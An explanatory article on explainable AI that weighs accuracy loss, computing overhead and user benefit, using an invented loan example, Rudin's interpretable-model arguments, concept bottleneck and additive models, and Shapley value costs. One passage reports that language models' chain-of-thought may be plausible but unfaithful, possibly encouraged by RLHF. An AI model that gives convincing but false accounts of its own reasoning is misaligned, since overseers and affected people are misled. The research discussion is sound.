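# When AI explanations cost more than they give: accuracy, development time and benefit to users

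## What is an explanation of an AI system, and what can it cost?

An explanation of an AI system is an account, in terms a person can follow, of why the system gave a particular output or how it works in general. Explainable AI is the field that tries to produce such accounts. This was fairly easy in the 1970s. MYCIN, a research prototype for diagnosing blood infections, ran on hand-written rules and could list the ones behind a diagnosis. A modern neural network computes its outputs using millions or billions of numbers set during training, and nobody can tell by reading those numbers why one person got a loan and another did not. Researchers call such a model a black box.

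Advocates of explainable AI hope that explanations will help people understand AI systems, check them, and trust them when trust is warranted. But an explanation is also an extra component, and it can reduce accuracy, add development time, or impair the reader's judgement.

### One refused loan, explained five ways

In an invented example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns 30,000 a year, owes 10,000 and has missed one payment in the past two years.

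Suppose the bank uses a simple scorecard: 2 points for every 1,000 of income, minus 1 point for every 1,000 of debt, minus 10 points for each missed payment. It lends to anyone with 50 points or more. The applicant gets 60 − 10 − 10 = 40. The visible weights are the explanation, and anyone can use them to redo the sum. This is an inherently interpretable model, one simple or structured enough that its own workings serve as the explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes such models as constrained in form. For instance, a model may be limited to a few variables, or its score may only be allowed to rise as one of the variables rises.

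If the bank replaces the scorecard with a large neural network that uses the same three facts and many more, it can still run a separate method on the finished network to explain its outputs. This is called a post hoc explanation. A common type is feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed to one output. The network might put this applicant's risk of default at 55 percent, compared with 20 percent for the average applicant. Feature attribution divides that 35-percentage-point difference among the inputs, with 18 points for the missed payment, 15 for the income and 2 for everything else. Many tools calculate these shares with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors.

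If the bank also asks for a photograph of the house that secures the loan, and an image model grades the house's condition, the attribution is a heatmap with the pixels that mattered most in red. If the roof is red, the heatmap shows only that the roof mattered, and the roof could be either sound or leaking. Rudin prints two heatmaps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

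A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the facts that would have changed the outcome. For example, the applicant might be told, "You would have been accepted with 5,000 more income." This is exactly right for the scorecard, since 5,000 more income adds the ten missing points. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed this form for automated decisions because it describes how a decision depends on external facts without revealing the model's internal workings. Several counterfactuals are usually true at once. The applicant would also have got the loan with no debt, or without the missed payment. But nobody can undo a missed payment, and Wachter and colleagues accept that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to report.

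Finally, the bank might give the whole file to a large language model. The model's chain of thought is the step-by-step text it writes before or with its answer. For example, it might write that the income is modest for the sum requested and that the applicant recently missed a payment, so the loan should be refused. This text is hard to assess because it reads like a loan officer's memo. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) separates two questions that researchers often confuse: whether the text is true to the file, and whether it captures the process that led to the answer. The text could report the income and the missed payment correctly even if the applicant's postcode was the deciding factor.

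An explanation's usefulness also depends on who reads it. A developer builds or maintains the system and wants to find faults, so a table of attributions over thousands of loan applications may be useful. An end user acts on the system's output or is affected by it, as the loan officer and the applicant are here. In 2017 Wachter and colleagues observed that machine-learning researchers had mostly focused on debugging and on approximations for other programmers. A person affected by a decision wants instead to understand it, contest it, and learn what to change next time. Evidence that an explanation helps developers is therefore weak evidence that it helps loan officers or applicants.

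### Faithful, or only convincing

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing the two. They consider a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the accompanying explanation is the model's real reasoning. In that situation, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind.

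They also invent a system to show how useful an unfaithful explanation can be. It supposedly highlights the words in a text that mattered to the model's answer, but it actually highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users trust highlighted words more than highlighted punctuation, so they tend to follow right answers and reject wrong ones, and they do better at their task even though every highlight is false. Better performance therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful. Asking people whether an explanation looks faithful won't work either, since anyone who could tell would already understand the model.

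Rudin goes further, arguing that post hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the network on every application, the bank could use it instead of the network. An explanation that agrees with the network on 90 percent of applications is wrong about the other 10 percent, and an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

Agreement on outputs is weak evidence that an explanation describes how a system works. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool widely used in the US justice system to predict who will commit further crimes. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a model that uses race can approximate one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin objects that the fitted model could not show whether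 COMPAS uses race.

Her remedy is to build interpretable models from the start. Jacovi and Goldberg reply that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs checking. Attention weights, the numbers by which many language models weigh the words of their input, were considered inherently interpretable until several research groups questioned this. The bank's scorecard passes such a check easily because it has only three weights and a sum. A more complex model deserves the same suspicion as a post hoc method.

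Language models make the problem more pressing because they are good at writing fluent, persuasive text. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers tune a model on people's ratings of its answers, may work against faithful self-explanations. This is a conjecture, but a reasonable one, because raters can reward an explanation for sounding right but cannot see the computation behind it. Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly, for instance by erasing the words an explanation marks as important and checking whether the answer changes. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), such tests rest on different assumptions, and their results can vary across tasks and models. A claim that an explanation is faithful therefore means little unless researchers say which test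 they used.

### Three costs, each with its own comparison

People who say explanations of AI systems aren't worth their drawbacks can mean quite different things. The model may be less accurate because its builders kept it simple enough to explain. The system may take longer to build or run. Or the person who reads the explanation may gain nothing from it, or be misled by it.

These drawbacks don't always occur together. A post hoc attribution doesn't change the bank's network, so it cannot make the predictions worse, but it takes computing time for every applicant. The scorecard can be explained without extra computing, but it may be wrong about more borrowers. With either one, the loan officer may make the same decisions as before.

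To measure lost accuracy, researchers run the interpretable model and the black box on the same applicants and count the errors. This doesn't require users, but both models must be built with equal care. Rudin questions whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and attribute the difference to interpretability.

Measuring time requires a different comparison, between the same system with the explanation switched on and switched off. The difference is the explanation overhead, the extra time or computing the explanation needs beyond the prediction itself. Developers' time also counts. Rudin points out that a black box with a separate explanation model gives developers two models to troubleshoot.

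An explanation's benefit to users has to be measured separately, in an experiment where people make decisions, and the result depends heavily on what the comparison group sees. Suppose loan officers working alone judge 65 percent of applications correctly, while officers who see the AI's answer judge 75 percent correctly, with or without an explanation. The ten-point gain then comes from the AI's answer, and the explanation has added nothing. The fair baseline is therefore AI-only support, in which people see the AI's answer without an explanation. A comparison with people who have no AI addresses a separate question, which is whether the bank should use the AI.

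*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports user studies on three datasets with an AI about as accurate as the participants. The AI's help improved results, but adding explanations did not improve them further. Explanations did make people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants received the AI's help in stages. Their accuracy rose when they saw its prediction, but the explanation that followed raised only their confidence.

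Even with the right baseline, a single accuracy figure can hide a bad trade. Say the AI is right on 80 of 100 applications and wrong on 20, and compare what the officers do with and without explanations:

| | AI-only support | AI answer with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted (of 80) | 70 | 76 |
| Wrong AI answers overruled (of 20) | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong AI answers accepted (of 20) | 10 | 16 |
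| Correct decisions in total | 80 | 80 |

The totals match, but officers with explanations accepted 16 of the AI's mistakes instead of 10. Overreliance is accepting the AI's answer when it is wrong. Error recovery is rejecting a wrong AI answer and giving the right one. When the only choices are to lend or to refuse, less overreliance means more error recovery, but with several options a person can reject a wrong answer and pick another wrong one. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports results close to those in the invented table. Reliance rose with explanations, much of the rise came on trials where the AI was wrong, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. The analysis was exploratory, so these findings are tentative.

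An officer who agrees with an AI's wrong answer might have made the same mistake unaided. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers and found more than one way to treat this case. The traditional view counts it as overreliance, while an alternative from 2023 considers only cases where the person's first decision differed from the AI's. Two experiments can therefore report different amounts of overreliance from identical behaviour. The alternative requires the person to decide before seeing the AI's answer, and 20 of the 22 papers used such a procedure.

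### Bonini's paradox

Some of the difficulty of explaining AI systems is older than AI and applies to models of any sort. As a model becomes more complete and realistic, it becomes as hard to understand as the thing it models, which Starbuck (2004) calls Bonini's paradox in *Why I Stopped Trying to Understand the Real World*. Charles Bonini built a computer simulation of a business firm that could quickly generate many years of decisions about prices and production. He admitted in his dissertation that he could not completely explain why the simulated firm behaved as it did. Starbuck argues that making the program record every step creates a data-analysis problem of its own, because a simulation takes so many tiny steps.

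An explanation of an AI system is a model of a model, and making it simple enough to use means leaving things out. Suppose a network rejects a loan application. The explanation "You needed 5,000 more in income" is short and usable, but it omits the applicant's debt and missed payment, and how the network would treat a slightly different applicant. A printout of every multiplication in the network would omit nothing, but no loan officer could use it.

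Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives this a mathematical form, measuring simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, where K(f) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the function f. Let f be the AI system and let g be an explanation that also maps inputs to outputs, with K(g) smaller than K(f). If g gave the same output as f on every input, the two would be the same function and K(g) would equal K(f), which contradicts the assumption. So every simpler explanation differs from the system on at least one input. The proof doesn't show how often they differ, and the difference might affect only one applicant in a billion. Rao also shows that an explanation for one region of the inputs, such as applicants similar to a given one, can be far simpler than an explanation of the whole system and still be accurate in that region.

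Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the quality of the AI to the picture. They measure it by perplexity, which is low when the AI gives high probability to the outputs that actually occur. Up to comparatively small terms, they prove that:

expected log-perplexity + length of a completely faithful explanation ≥ expected complexity of the true output, given the input

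In an environment as complex as open-ended conversation, the right-hand side is very large, so either the AI performs badly or the explanation is too long for a person to take in. An explanation is "completely faithful" here only if one can use it alone to compute the AI's output probabilities for any input, to any precision. Hardly any applicant wants that. Suzuki and Wang conclude that explanations should cover only the parts of the AI's behaviour that matter for the application.

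Jacovi and Goldberg reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. They expect that strictly faithful explanations will probably never be found, and they propose judging whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or group of inputs. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, goes further, arguing that models can be useful even when both they and their explanations are incorrect. How much an explanation can leave out surely depends on the reader. An applicant who wants to know what to change can tolerate gaps that would keep a developer from finding a fault.

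As an account of the model, the scorecard avoids the paradox because it is both short and complete. But the model itself leaves out most of what decides whether a person repays a loan, and this omission may or may not make it less accurate.

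## Does an interpretable model predict less accurately?

An interpretable model usually loses little accuracy, and sometimes none, on tables with meaningful columns, such as income, debt and missed payments. The loss can be larger on photographs and free text, where it depends a good deal on how much work the builders put in.

People expect a trade-off because an interpretable model has to meet a constraint, such as using at most five variables, whereas a post hoc explanation leaves the network's accuracy unchanged. The models that meet the constraint are only some of those the bank could have built, so on the training data the best of them can't be more accurate than the best model overall. The constrained model can still be more accurate on new applicants, because a very flexible model may also learn chance patterns in its training data.

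In *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Crook, Schlüter and Speith (2023) state the claim that for some real-world tasks, raising a model's performance necessarily lowers its explainability, and vice versa. Rudin calls it a myth that there is *necessarily* a trade-off. Because the claim covers only some tasks, she could be right about credit scoring while the claim holds for recognising images. Much of the dispute is about how many tasks involve a trade-off.

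### Rudin's case against the trade-off

Rudin starts with a chart from DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which accuracy falls smoothly as explainability rises. The curve isn't based on data, and its axes have no units. She thinks many researchers never try to build an interpretable model because they believe the chart.

Cynthia Rudin found counterexamples while predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that included repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 percent. The bigger gains, which a contest on a fixed dataset would miss, came when analysts could read a model, notice a false assumption or an error in the data, fix it and train again. The most accurate predictors they found were sparse models, which use few variables.

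In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as the explained black boxes, and an interpretable entry from her own group won a prize.

Her best-known comparison is between COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, and a three-rule model produced by a learning algorithm called CORELS. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors as input. The three-rule model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of correct and false alarms. The long questionnaire may even make COMPAS less accurate in practice, because if clerks mistype 1 percent of the entries, more than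 half of all forms contain a mistake.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because, according to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS by hand and it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison suggests that secrecy did not make COMPAS more accurate, but it provides little evidence about neural networks. The broader studies of recidivism she cites are more relevant because they compared standard and interpretable machine-learning methods. They found the two about equally accurate across many definitions of reoffending and many types of crime.

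CORELS finds its rules by minimising a sum:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ is how much accuracy the builder will give up to have one fewer rule. At λ = 0.01, the method adds another rule only if the rule cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. The method therefore trades accuracy for fewer rules, but Rudin claims that on many datasets the loss of accuracy is close to zero.

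Rudin has a possible explanation for this. She uses the term "Rashomon set", after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, for all the models whose accuracy on a dataset is within a small margin of the best one. Because data are finite and noisy, this set may be large. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files, but one repays and the other defaults. Even a complex model can't tell them apart from those files, and cases like this allow many different models to score about the same. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to include a simple model. Rudin suspects that large sets are common, because random forests (which combine many decision trees), neural networks and other quite different methods often perform similarly on the same data.

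### Images, text and the effort it takes

Crook and colleagues point out that this argument assumes two things Rudin does not rigorously establish: that Rashomon sets are usually large and that large ones contain simple models. A model from a simple family can also be complex. A decision tree with thousands of branches, for example, is too large for anyone to understand. And even if a simple, accurate model exists, it may be hard to find. Finding the optimal decision tree is an NP-hard problem, which means that no known method is sure to finish in a reasonable time on large cases.

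The stronger objection concerns data whose individual inputs mean little by themselves. The brightness of one pixel, for example, means almost nothing, unlike a count of missed payments. For decades engineers wrote features for images and text by hand, or derived simple ones automatically, and performance stayed poor. Deep networks then learned their own features from pixels and words, and outperformed the older methods. Crook and colleagues infer that some domains contain "hidden patterns", complicated combinations of inputs that help prediction but that nobody can state simply. Nearly everyone can understand a sentence, yet people have struggled to write down how they do it in a form a computer can use. Decades of failure make a simple model unlikely in such domains, though they don't prove that none exists.

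Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains on images, and in response offers a design from her own group. Their prototype network compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a species. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they came from. But a deep network still computes the similarities, so only the last step is really open to inspection. A person can see which two heads the model matched, but not why it rated them as similar.

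Both sides agree that interpretable models can take a lot of work. Rudin writes that they need domain expertise and hard computation, but that for high-stakes decisions this costs less than using a flawed model. Crook and colleagues add development time to the trade-off between performance and explainability. They argue that for a given development time, better performance on some tasks means less explainability, but that more time may improve both. The bank's analysts might have to choose between a good network and a mediocre scorecard if they had only a week, but with six months they might find a scorecard as accurate as the network.

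Crook and colleagues complain that Rudin allows the extra time only for the interpretable model. Their complaint seems fair, because the analysts could also spend those six months investigating the network with post hoc tools. But their own three-dimensional graph of time, performance and explainability is an idealised drawing, with no more data behind it than DARPA's. A proper test would give teams equal budgets to build both kinds of system for the same task.

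### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a network into two stages, the first of which learns from people's labels of what is in each image. For a knee x-ray, the first stage estimates ten things radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second stage computes the severity of arthritis using only those ten estimates. A radiologist who notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image can correct that estimate, and the second stage recomputes the severity.

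They tested the design on 36,369 x-ray examples and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For the bird photographs, the concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour. The x-ray error below is the root mean square error on a severity scale from 0 to 3.

| Model | X-ray error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, stages trained separately | 0.435 | 24.0% |
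| Bottleneck, stages trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy. That makes sense, because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. Koh and colleagues call the results on birds comparable, which is generous to the separately trained version, whose error was 6.5 points higher. Training the stages together closes most of the gap because the model can adjust its concepts to suit the final answer, but correcting the concepts afterwards then works less well. The bottleneck also learned from concept labels that the standard network did not have. When an ordinary network learned from the same labels (last row), the bottleneck's best result on birds was 3.7 points behind.

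The constraint can also reduce errors. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto one type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The standard network misidentified 62.7 percent of the birds, while the jointly trained bottleneck misidentified 48.2 percent. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts cut the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, but the corrections came from stored labels and no radiologist took part.

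*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) argued that these models may discard useful information by reducing an image to a short list of concepts. It also found, using post hoc methods, that the learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the images, so a stage labelled "wing colour" may respond to something other than the wing.

Later designs let more information through the bottleneck. A concept embedding model (CEM) gives each concept a list of numbers instead of a single score, a probabilistic version (ProbCBM) represents uncertainty about each concept, and an energy-based version (ECBM) learns concepts and answers jointly. In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) compared these designs on pictures of invented robots, using a rule they had set to determine each robot's type from its body parts. An ordinary network got 88 percent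 right. The original bottleneck design scored 84.5 percent when given exactly the concepts in the rule, and 92.0 percent after all uncertain concepts were corrected without error.

Real annotators wouldn't know the rule, so Skirzyński and colleagues also used the concepts that people would list from a sample showing only six of the ten foot shapes. The original design's accuracy fell to 77.6 percent, or 85.7 percent with perfect corrections. The newer designs, CEM and ProbCBM, recovered much of the loss, reaching about 86 percent without any corrections. But none of the four outperformed the ordinary network, even with perfect corrections, because nobody can correct a concept that isn't on the list. Imperfect corrections help less. Even with the right concepts, a simulated expert who was right 80 percent of the time and corrected everything uncertain brought the original design only to 86.0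 percent.

A task with 50 concepts needs 50 labels for every image, so developers often let another AI model do the labelling. This can make the explanation unfaithful. When Skirzyński and colleagues used machine-made labels, replacing the model's concept scores with the true values lowered accuracy from 71.9 to 53.6 percent. The cause is leakage, which means that some of the accuracy had come from information that the concept names didn't describe. For example, the first stage might score "pointy feet" at 0.62 for one robot and 0.71 for another, and the second stage can use that difference as a hint about something else. To check this, the researchers rounded the model's own scores to yes or no. This changed none of its stated concepts, but accuracy dropped by a similar amount.

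Another recent variant replaces the list of concepts with a written caption, and a text classifier sees only the caption. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), adding one typical concept of the correct class to the caption raised accuracy by 12.2 to 13.8 percentage points on the classes the model most often got wrong. The classifier evidently responds to changes in its captions, but choosing the added concept required knowing the correct class, so a user could not expect the same gain.

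A bottleneck model did much better than an ordinary network at checking images of completed Sudoku boards. Skirzyński and colleagues used one concept for each of the 27 rows, columns and blocks. The models could pass doubtful boards to a person, but had to be right on 99 percent of the boards they decided. The ordinary network could decide only 2.6 percent of the boards, while the original bottleneck design decided 79.8 percent. A board is valid only if all 27 parts are, and the bottleneck model could learn to check the parts separately from learning to combine the results. The researchers expect a similar advantage in checking forms, which also have to meet many conditions at once.

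### Additive models

For tables, the main interpretable rival to the black box is the additive model. It computes one contribution from each input and adds them up:

F(x) = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a constant, x₁ to xₙ are the inputs, and each f is a function of only one input. The bank's scorecard is an additive model in which every function is a straight line. A generalised additive model (GAM) allows curves, so the points for income could rise steeply until income reaches 40,000 and then level off. In a neural additive model, a small neural network learns each curve. With either model, the bank can print the curves and a loan officer can read each input's contribution from them.

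A model that adds one curve for income to another for debt cannot express that debt is dangerous mainly for people with low incomes. That requires an interaction term, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂), which depends on income and debt together. The reader then has to study a surface instead of two curves. The number of possible surfaces grows quickly, since 3 inputs form 3 pairs and 13 inputs form 78.

According to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026), additive models lose accuracy when the outcome depends mainly on interactions among many inputs, but they remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, particularly small datasets. Boosted decision trees are a harder test, since they generally outperform neural networks on such data. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) tested an additive model with interactions on TALENT, a large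 suite of tabular tasks. It ranked in the top third of the methods compared, which is a good result for an interpretable model, though some black boxes did better.

In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) measured how feature interactions affect both explanations and accuracy. They define an explanation as the smallest set of inputs that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction even if the other inputs vary within set limits.

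On the scorecard, for example, the refused applicant has 40 points and needs 50. Suppose her income and debt may each vary by up to 3,000, and her missed payments by one. A higher income could add 6 points, a lower debt 3, and a clean payment record 10. Income and debt together add at most 9, so she would be refused with any income and debt in these ranges, and the missed payment alone is a sufficient explanation. The bank can find this explanation quickly because it can calculate each input's largest effect separately and add them up. If the model included an interaction between income and debt, the effect of a lower debt would depend on her income, and the bank would have to check combinations. Refaeli and colleagues prove that finding the smallest explanation for a model with interactions is, in the worst case, as hard as for an unrestricted neural network, even when each term involves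 only a few inputs.

They compared a model without interactions, a model with every pair, and a sparse model that allows pairs only within small groups of inputs:

| | No interactions | Every pair | Pairs in small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Housing, accuracy | 86.2% | 88.9% | 87.8% |
| California Housing, inputs in explanation | 1.22 | 1.57 | 1.26 |
| COMPAS data, accuracy | 66.5% | 67.4% | 68.0% |
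| COMPAS data, inputs in explanation | 3.69 | 6.58 | 2.56 |
| Heart Disease, accuracy | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.2% |
| Heart Disease, inputs in explanation | 2.85 | 3.79 | 2.46 |

Accuracy clearly improved only on the housing data, by 2.7 percentage points, or about 110 of the 4,128 test cases. On the COMPAS data, the largest gain was 16 of 1,056 people, which could be chance. On the heart disease data, interactions did not improve accuracy.

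The explanations in the middle column are longer partly because of how they were found. To keep the search manageable when the model included every pair of inputs, Refaeli and colleagues used a stricter test that can require more inputs than necessary. On the housing data they could also search exhaustively, and the true smallest explanations averaged 1.26 inputs, hardly more than without interactions.

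Larger interactions made the model harder to explain. On a bicycle-hire dataset, accuracy rose from 91.6 percent with pairs to 91.8 with groups of three and 93.0 with groups of four. The average explanation grew from 2.82 to 3.37 inputs, but with groups of four the method produced a usable explanation for only 1,096 of 3,450 cases within an hour each. Those cases were probably easier to explain, so the average across all cases is likely higher.

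Refaeli and colleagues also compared additive models with ordinary neural networks on two medical datasets. They chose the additive models' interactions by analysing a trained network. The additive model scored 72.7 percent on diabetes, against 75.3 for the ordinary network, and 83.6 percent on heart disease, against 86.9. These gaps amount to four of the 154 patients in the diabetes test set and two of the 61 in the heart disease test set, too few to establish whether the additive constraint reduced accuracy.

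A short explanation of one decision doesn't make the whole model readable. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that when additive models include pairs of variables, the surfaces showing each pair's joint effect are often too jagged for a practitioner to interpret or check against existing knowledge of the subject. His alternative restricts every surface to a single smooth hill whose sides may slope differently. On six tabular benchmarks, its accuracy matched that of standard additive models and came close to that of models with unrestricted pairs. By that measure, making the interactions readable lost much of the accuracy they had added.

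## How much computing and development time do explanations take?

A bank that keeps its neural network because the scorecard is less accurate needs computing time to produce explanations, and its developers need time to build and maintain the software that does so. In published tests, one explanation took anywhere from less than a millisecond to about a quarter of a second. A loan officer wouldn't notice such a delay, but it might be too long for a system that makes thousands of decisions a second. The developers' time is much harder to estimate, because hardly anyone has measured it.

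### Why exact Shapley values take so long

To calculate a Shapley value, a feature attribution tool looks at how much the network's output changes when it learns one more fact about the applicant. The change depends on what the network already knows, so the Shapley value is the average change over every order in which the facts could arrive, as *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) puts it. For input i out of n inputs, the formula is:

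φᵢ = sum over every subset S of the other inputs of [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i added) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the network's output when it receives only those inputs. The exclamation mark means factorial, so 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, and 0! = 1. The first bracket is a weight equal to the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before input i.

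In the loan example, the network estimated a 55 percent risk of default, compared with 20 percent for the average applicant. To keep the sum short, treat the network as having three inputs: the income, the missed payment and everything else. Three inputs form 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 subsets, counting the empty one, and the method needs a risk estimate for each. The invented table below contains all eight estimates, in pairs with and without the income:

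| What the network already knows | Risk without income | Risk with income | Change | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 30% | 10 | 1/3 |
| Missed payment | 33% | 53% | 20 | 1/6 |
| Everything else | 22% | 32% | 10 | 1/6 |
| Missed payment and everything else | 35% | 55% | 20 | 1/3 |

The Shapley value for income is 10/3 + 20/6 + 10/6 + 20/3 = 15 percentage points. The same eight estimates give 18 points for the missed payment and 2 for everything else. The three values add up to the 35-point difference between this applicant and the average one.

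A low income counts for 10 points on its own and for 20 when the network is also given the missed payment. Because of this interaction, the method has to try different subsets. On the scorecard, which has no interactions, a low income would take the same number of points off the applicant's score in every row, so one row would be enough.

Each additional input doubles the number of subsets. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, 20 have about a million, and 30 have about 1.07 billion. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for computing Shapley values, gives this exponential growth as the reason the exact formula becomes impractical. At one millisecond per subset, computing the exact values for one applicant with 30 inputs would take more than 12 days.

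Even that estimate is too low, because most networks can't leave an input blank. To hide the income, the method might fill in the incomes of 100 other applicants and average the network's answers, which takes 100 runs for one subset. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), whether an estimated Shapley value is correct also depends on how the hidden inputs are filled in, however carefully the rest of the calculation is done.

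### Two shortcuts, Kernel SHAP and TreeSHAP

SHAP is a family of methods that Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced to make Shapley values practical. The general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, runs the network on a sample of subsets, often a few hundred, and then fits a simple additive formula to the results:

estimated output = φ₀ + the sum of φᵢ for every input i in the subset

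For each sampled subset, Kernel SHAP squares the difference between this formula and the network's output and multiplies it by a weight. It chooses the values of φ that make the total smallest. A subset of s inputs out of n gets the weight:

(n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

where C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. With 30 inputs, a subset containing a single input gets a weight of 1/30, while a subset of 15 inputs gets about one forty-millionth of that. For the empty subset and the full one the weight would be infinite, so Kernel SHAP requires the formula to match the network exactly on those two.

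Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, fitting the formula to every subset gives the exact Shapley values. Fitting it to a sample of subsets gives an estimate. An older approach averaged over a random sample of orders, but in the 2016 tests the regression gave much more accurate estimates for models with interactions.

Kernel SHAP works with any model, since it needs only the model's inputs and outputs, but its estimates can be noisy. Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic*, applied it to image classifiers that divide each picture into 49 patches. They ran it twice on the same classifiers, using 500 altered versions of every picture each time. Judging by their reported overlap, the two runs agreed on only about three of the ten most important patches, when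 picking patches at random would give about two matches. A bank that saves computing time by using fewer altered versions of each application may therefore give an applicant an explanation that would change if the bank ran the method again.

Decision trees allow a better shortcut. A tree is a series of questions, such as whether the income is below 25,000, and each answer leads to another question or to a final estimate, called a leaf. If the income is hidden, the method can follow both branches and weight them by how many training cases went each way. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) describes TreeSHAP, which does this for all subsets at once by tracking, as it moves through the tree, what proportion of the subsets of each size would reach each leaf. For a model that adds up many trees, TreeSHAP adds up the results for each tree.

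TreeSHAP needs far less computation than testing every subset of inputs. For T trees with at most L leaves and a depth of D questions, *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) gives its time as proportional to T × L × D², compared with T × L × M × 2ᴹ for testing every subset of M inputs. With 100 trees, 64 leaves, a depth of 6 and 30 inputs, that is about 230,000 steps instead of 206 trillion. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) reduces the D² to D, which helps most with deep trees. But TreeSHAP cannot explain every kind of model, as *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) notes. It relies on the structure of decision trees, so it can't be used on the bank's neural network.

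### Measured delays

Even with TreeSHAP, two models of nearly equal accuracy can differ greatly in how long they take to explain. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, compared models that detect attacks on networks of internet-connected devices using 39 measurements of the traffic. One was a single decision tree, one a random forest of 150 trees, and one a boosted model of 300 trees built with XGBoost, a widely used software library. All three classified about 98 percent of a balanced test set correctly. These are the times for 5,000 cases:

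| | Prediction, all cases | Explanation, all cases | Ratio | Time per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single tree | 0.0004 s | 5.6 s | 13,026 | 1.1 ms |
| Random forest | 0.025 s | 701 s | 28,217 | 140 ms |
| XGBoost | 0.004 s | 1.5 s | 358 | 0.3 ms |

The random forest took 476 times as long to explain as XGBoost, although it had half as many trees. This is probably because Tolay allowed the forest's trees to be 20 questions deep and XGBoost's only 8. Under the TreeSHAP formula, computing time rises with both depth and the number of leaves, and deeper trees can have far more leaves. Explaining the full test set of about 3.1 million cases would take an estimated 120 hours for the forest and about 15 minutes for XGBoost.

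Tolay warns against judging explanation overhead by the ratio alone. The single tree's ratio is much larger than XGBoost's, yet each of its explanations takes only about a millisecond. The ratio is large because the tree classifies all 5,000 cases in less than half a millisecond.

The ratio also depends on how many cases the computer processes at once. For one case, the random forest's prediction took 14 milliseconds and the explanation took 126, a ratio of about 9. For 5,000 cases, the ratio was more than 28,000, because predicting them all together took hardly longer than predicting one, while each explanation took as long as before. A developer could accurately report either ratio for the same model, so the time per explanation is more informative than both.

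Tolay timed the 5,000 explanations only once for each model, on a ten-core computer rather than the small network devices where such a detector might run. The exact figures will differ on other machines, but a 476-fold difference is too large to be chance variation in a single run.

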